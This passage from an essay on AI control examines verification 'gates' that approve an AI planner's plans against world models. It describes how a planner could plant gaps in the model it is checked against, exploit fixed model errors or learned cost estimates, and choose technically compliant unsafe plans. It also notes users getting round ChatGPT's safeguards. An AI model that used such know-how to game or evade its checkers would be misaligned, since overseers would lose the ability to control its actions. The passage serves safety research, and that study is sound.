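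Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write much of a world model as code, and under Ammann's programme people and AI agents would develop models together. If the planner, or a close copy of it, drafts the model later used to check its plans, it could put a gap in that model before the game starts. Auditors would then have to look for deliberate errors, which are probably harder to find than accidental ones.

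### Accepting only what is safe in every model

The framework's main answer is to use a set of models instead of one. Suppose a delivery drone must never let its battery fall below 10%, and the designer doesn't know exactly how much power it uses. A single model might assume the drone uses 2% of its battery per kilometre, while a set might include every value from 2% to 3%. If the true figure is 2.5%, the drone can safely fly 36 km on a full charge.

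| Gate | Longest trip it accepts | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 2% per km | 45 km | Accepts unsafe trips of 36 to 45 km |
| Every model from 2% to 3% | 30 km | Rejects safe trips of 30 to 36 km |

A planner that gets a higher reward for longer trips will choose 45 km under the first gate, and the drone will run out of power after 40 km. Under the second gate, the planner will choose 30 km, and the drone will return with 25% of its charge left.

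With a set of models $\mathcal{M}$, the gate accepts a plan only if

$$\max_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\ \big[1-\psi(\pi,m)\big]\le\delta$$

If the true world is in $\mathcal{M}$, every plan that passes has a probability of harm of at most $\delta$. The designer, as Stackelberg leader, has therefore allowed for every possible response and doesn't need to know the planner's objective, search effort or gaming cost. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's method also guards against the worst case, but over a set of possible gaming costs.

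The gate rejects the safe trips between 30 and 36 km, which are a sixth of all safe trips if requests are spread evenly. This share rises quickly as more conditions become uncertain. If ten separate conditions could each raise the drone's power use by up to 20%, the worst case is $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2 times the basic estimate, and the gate accepts only trips up to about a sixth as long as the basic estimate would allow. The gate also gives no protection against conditions outside the set. In a headwind that raises the true power use to 3.5%, trips of 26 to 30 km pass the gate and break the rule.

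Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a probability distribution over models, so a gate could use the average risk. Whether the average is enough depends on what the planner knows. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely versions of the world and 1,000 plans, and each plan does harm in exactly one version, a different one for each plan. Every plan has an average risk of 0.1%, so a gate with a 1% limit accepts them all. A planner that knows no more than the gate will pick the harmful plan one time in 1,000, but one that knows which version is real, and gains from the harm, will pick it every time. A gate that requires safety in every version stops this planner, but it rejects all 1,000 plans, 999 of which are safe in the real version.

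People are the hardest part of the world to model, so the proposal is for the model to list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the plan is safe for each possibility. Suppose a hospital robot needs 1.5 seconds to stop and a person can move up to 2 metres per second in any direction. The gate would require the robot to stay at least 3 metres from people while it is moving. This prevents the planner from relying on a wrong prediction that people will step aside, but it also means the robot can never drive past anyone in a corridor 2.5 metres wide.

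If the model may be slightly wrong at each step, the guarantee also weakens as plans get longer, as it does under the simulation lemma. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving plans for a limited time and then verifying again. This helps if observations between approvals correct the model, but the time limit alone doesn't reduce the total risk, because the same number of steps still runs.

A monitor could do some of that while the plan runs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose comparing what happens with what the model predicted and switching to a trusted backup if the two differ. In the headwind, the drone's battery reads 82.5% after 5 km, below the 85% that even the most pessimistic model in the set predicts, so the monitor can send it home in time. The monitor would miss the split order, because both deliveries arrive as the model predicted.

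### A gate that an adversary couldn't get past

In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a small gate with an exact verifier and let adversaries attack it. One task was to run a household battery for 24 steps without exceeding the limits of the battery or the grid connection. A trusted solver can do this safely but slowly, so the gate is designed to use plans that an untrusted source produces more quickly, when possible.

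1. The source, which may be a language model, drafts the next four actions.
2. The verifier simulates them and cuts the draft off before the first action that would break a limit.
3. The gate keeps the longest remaining part that isn't too expensive, and runs it.
4. If nothing remains, the trusted solver chooses one action, which the verifier also checks.

For the third step, let $g$ be the cost of the actions, and let $\hat V(s)$ and $\hat V(s')$ be the estimated cost of the rest of the task before and after them. The gate requires

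$$g+\hat V(s')\le(1+\tau)\,\hat V(s)$$

When $\tau=0.04$ and the estimated remaining cost is 100, a draft that costs 10 passes if it leaves an estimated 92 and fails if it leaves an estimated 95. A neural network produces these estimates, so they can be wrong.

An action runs only if the verifier accepts it, so the gated system never breaks a limit, whatever the source drafts, provided that the verifier is exact and the solver can always supply a safe action. In the experiments, one 12-billion-parameter language model broke a limit in 98% of episodes when its drafts ran directly and in none when they went through the gate. The gated version cost 3.2% more than using the solver at every step but called the solver 67% less often.

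An adversary that knew the verifier, the cost estimates and the battery's behaviour, and replanned at every step to cause violations, broke a limit in every episode without the gate and in none with it. The gate rejected every plan the adversary drafted, so the solver had to produce all the plans and the time savings disappeared. Other adversaries tried to raise costs while staying within the limits. One, a neural network trained to do this, produced plans that cost 57% more than the solver's when run directly and 1.4% more when run through the gate. On a second task, deciding which power stations to switch on, an adversary with no restraint on cost used the gate's entire nominal allowance for extra cost but caused no violations.

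The adversaries could do damage only where the gate relied on a learned estimate, $\hat V$. They could exploit its errors to raise costs, but the safety check never uses $\hat V$. Zhou and colleagues prove that if an approximate score decides safety, an action that violates the limit by less than the score's error may pass.

### Random errors and chosen errors

These adversaries were tested against a verifier that predicted the battery's behavior exactly. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues added random noise to the verifier's predictions of the next state, up to 20% of the possible range, while the battery behaved as before. Over 100 episodes at each of seven noise levels, the gate never accepted an unsafe draft. It only became more conservative, and the reduction in solver calls fell from 63.5% to 44.5%.

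This is only weak evidence that the gate tolerates a wrong world model. If the noise is equally likely to push a prediction up or down, a draft that overfills the battery by 1% of its range should pass nearly half the time at the highest noise level. The lack of false acceptances therefore suggests that hardly any drafts were unsafe. In another experiment, the verifier accepted everything from a simple forecast-based source even with the cost check switched off, so that source never broke a limit. The noise test probably used the same source, since the gate's savings without noise were almost the same. If so, the noisy verifier had no unsafe drafts to accept.

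Bounded noise is also the easy case. If the designer knows that predictions are never wrong by more than 5% of the battery's range, the verifier can require a 5% margin at both ends, and no planner can get an unsafe action approved. The drawback is that plans can't use the top and bottom 5% of the battery.

A planner would exploit an error that is the same every time and larger than the designer allowed for. Suppose the battery has aged and now safely holds 9 kWh, but the verifier still uses a limit of 10 kWh. Ordinary drafts charge it only to 8 kWh, so a test on them would find no violations. An adversary that charges it to 9.5 kWh would exceed the safe limit every time, and the verifier would approve each plan. The trusted solver might do the same, because it also plans with the 10 kWh limit.

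A harder test would plant a fixed error like this one and let an adversary search for it, using acceptances and rejections as feedback. The robot experiments on the Wall task came close to this, because the search settled on plans that relied on a fixed error in the world model even though it wasn't designed to find one.

### Would a planner work against its checker?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that most proposals for controlling AI use one model to train or check another, and fail if the main system can exploit its helper. It rates this risk by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. The incentive is strongest when the helper provides the training signal, because fooling the helper then earns reward. It is much weaker for a single test at the end of training. The system isn't trained against such a test, may have little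 information about it, and has a reason to cheat only if it understands the situation and has long-term goals.

A gate is closer to the training signal than to the single final test if it checks thousands of plans and explains each rejection, and closer to the final test if it checks one plan per task and the planner learns nothing from the result.

The essay also gives evidence that capable systems can be easy to fool. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, lost 97% of its games to an attacker trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Guarantees against attack also came with lower accuracy. The best image classifier with proven resistance to tiny alterations was 77.8% accurate when an attacker could make such alterations, while the best ordinary classifier was 91.0% accurate on unaltered images.

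Some researchers doubt that safety measures need to withstand this kind of pressure from the planner. They argue that a system trying to break its own safeguards has already gone badly wrong, and that the effort should go into not building one. They also doubt that planning is a search for whatever fools the checker. People build on methods that have worked before instead of considering every conceivable plan and choosing the one that impresses them most, and a planner that learned from experience might do the same. A delivery planner, for example, has had plenty of practice at finding roads but was never rewarded in training for looking for mistakes in the map.

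The other side replies that the planner doesn't need to look for mistakes. If a bridge has closed but the map still shows it, the route across the river appears to be the shortest. Conditions also change after training, which opens new gaps that no penalty has taught the planner to avoid.

I think this mostly settles the matter for gaps that make a plan look better by the planner's own measure, such as the closed bridge, because ordinary planning is enough to find them. The doubters have a stronger case about gaps without that benefit, which only a planner trying to get around the gate would seek out. The robot results suggest that the first kind is common but not universal, because nearly half of the combinations tested lost few or none of the problems they had solved.

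The adversary may also be a person. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A user who writes the planner's instructions can direct its search towards the gate's weak points, even if the planner is well-behaved.

### Objections to proofs about the physical world

Critics of the framework say that proofs work on symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for a human body or an economy. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a gate that lets a machine make a DNA sequence only if the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. Critics reply that predicting whether an unfamiliar virus would make people ill would require detailed simulations of human bodies over long periods, which is far beyond current biology.

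The gate could treat every sequence that resembles a known pathogen as dangerous without predicting the illness, just as the drone's gate assumes the highest plausible power use. That would block some vaccine research, and the designer would still have to decide what to do with sequences that resemble nothing known. Rejecting them all would make the machine useless for new work, and accepting them could let a dangerous one through.

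Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection by pointing out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so others can challenge them. This is a good reason to prefer the framework to informal argument, but the assumptions can still be false, and a planner that best-responds to the gate will tend to choose plans for which they are false.

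Their other answer is that an AI system dangerous enough to worry about must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But the planner may have the accurate model while the gate has a cruder one that people can audit, as in the example of the 1,000 plans. The gate also has to rule out every harmful effect, while the planner has to predict only the effects it wants. A company, for example, can forecast a factory's output very well without knowing what the factory's waste will do to the river.

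The specification can fail in the same way as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may fail once a capable system optimises against it. Partly for this reason, they want specifications that a plan can satisfy completely, so that the planner gains nothing by optimising further. This removes the pressure to find more extreme plans, but a planner with its own reasons for preferring an unsafe plan can still gain by finding an unsafe plan that technically complies.

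They are more confident about narrow properties, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA machine that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. The machine's designer has far less of the world to model. For the listed sequences, the proof would hold against any planner as long as the hardware behaves as modeled, but a planner could still request a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.
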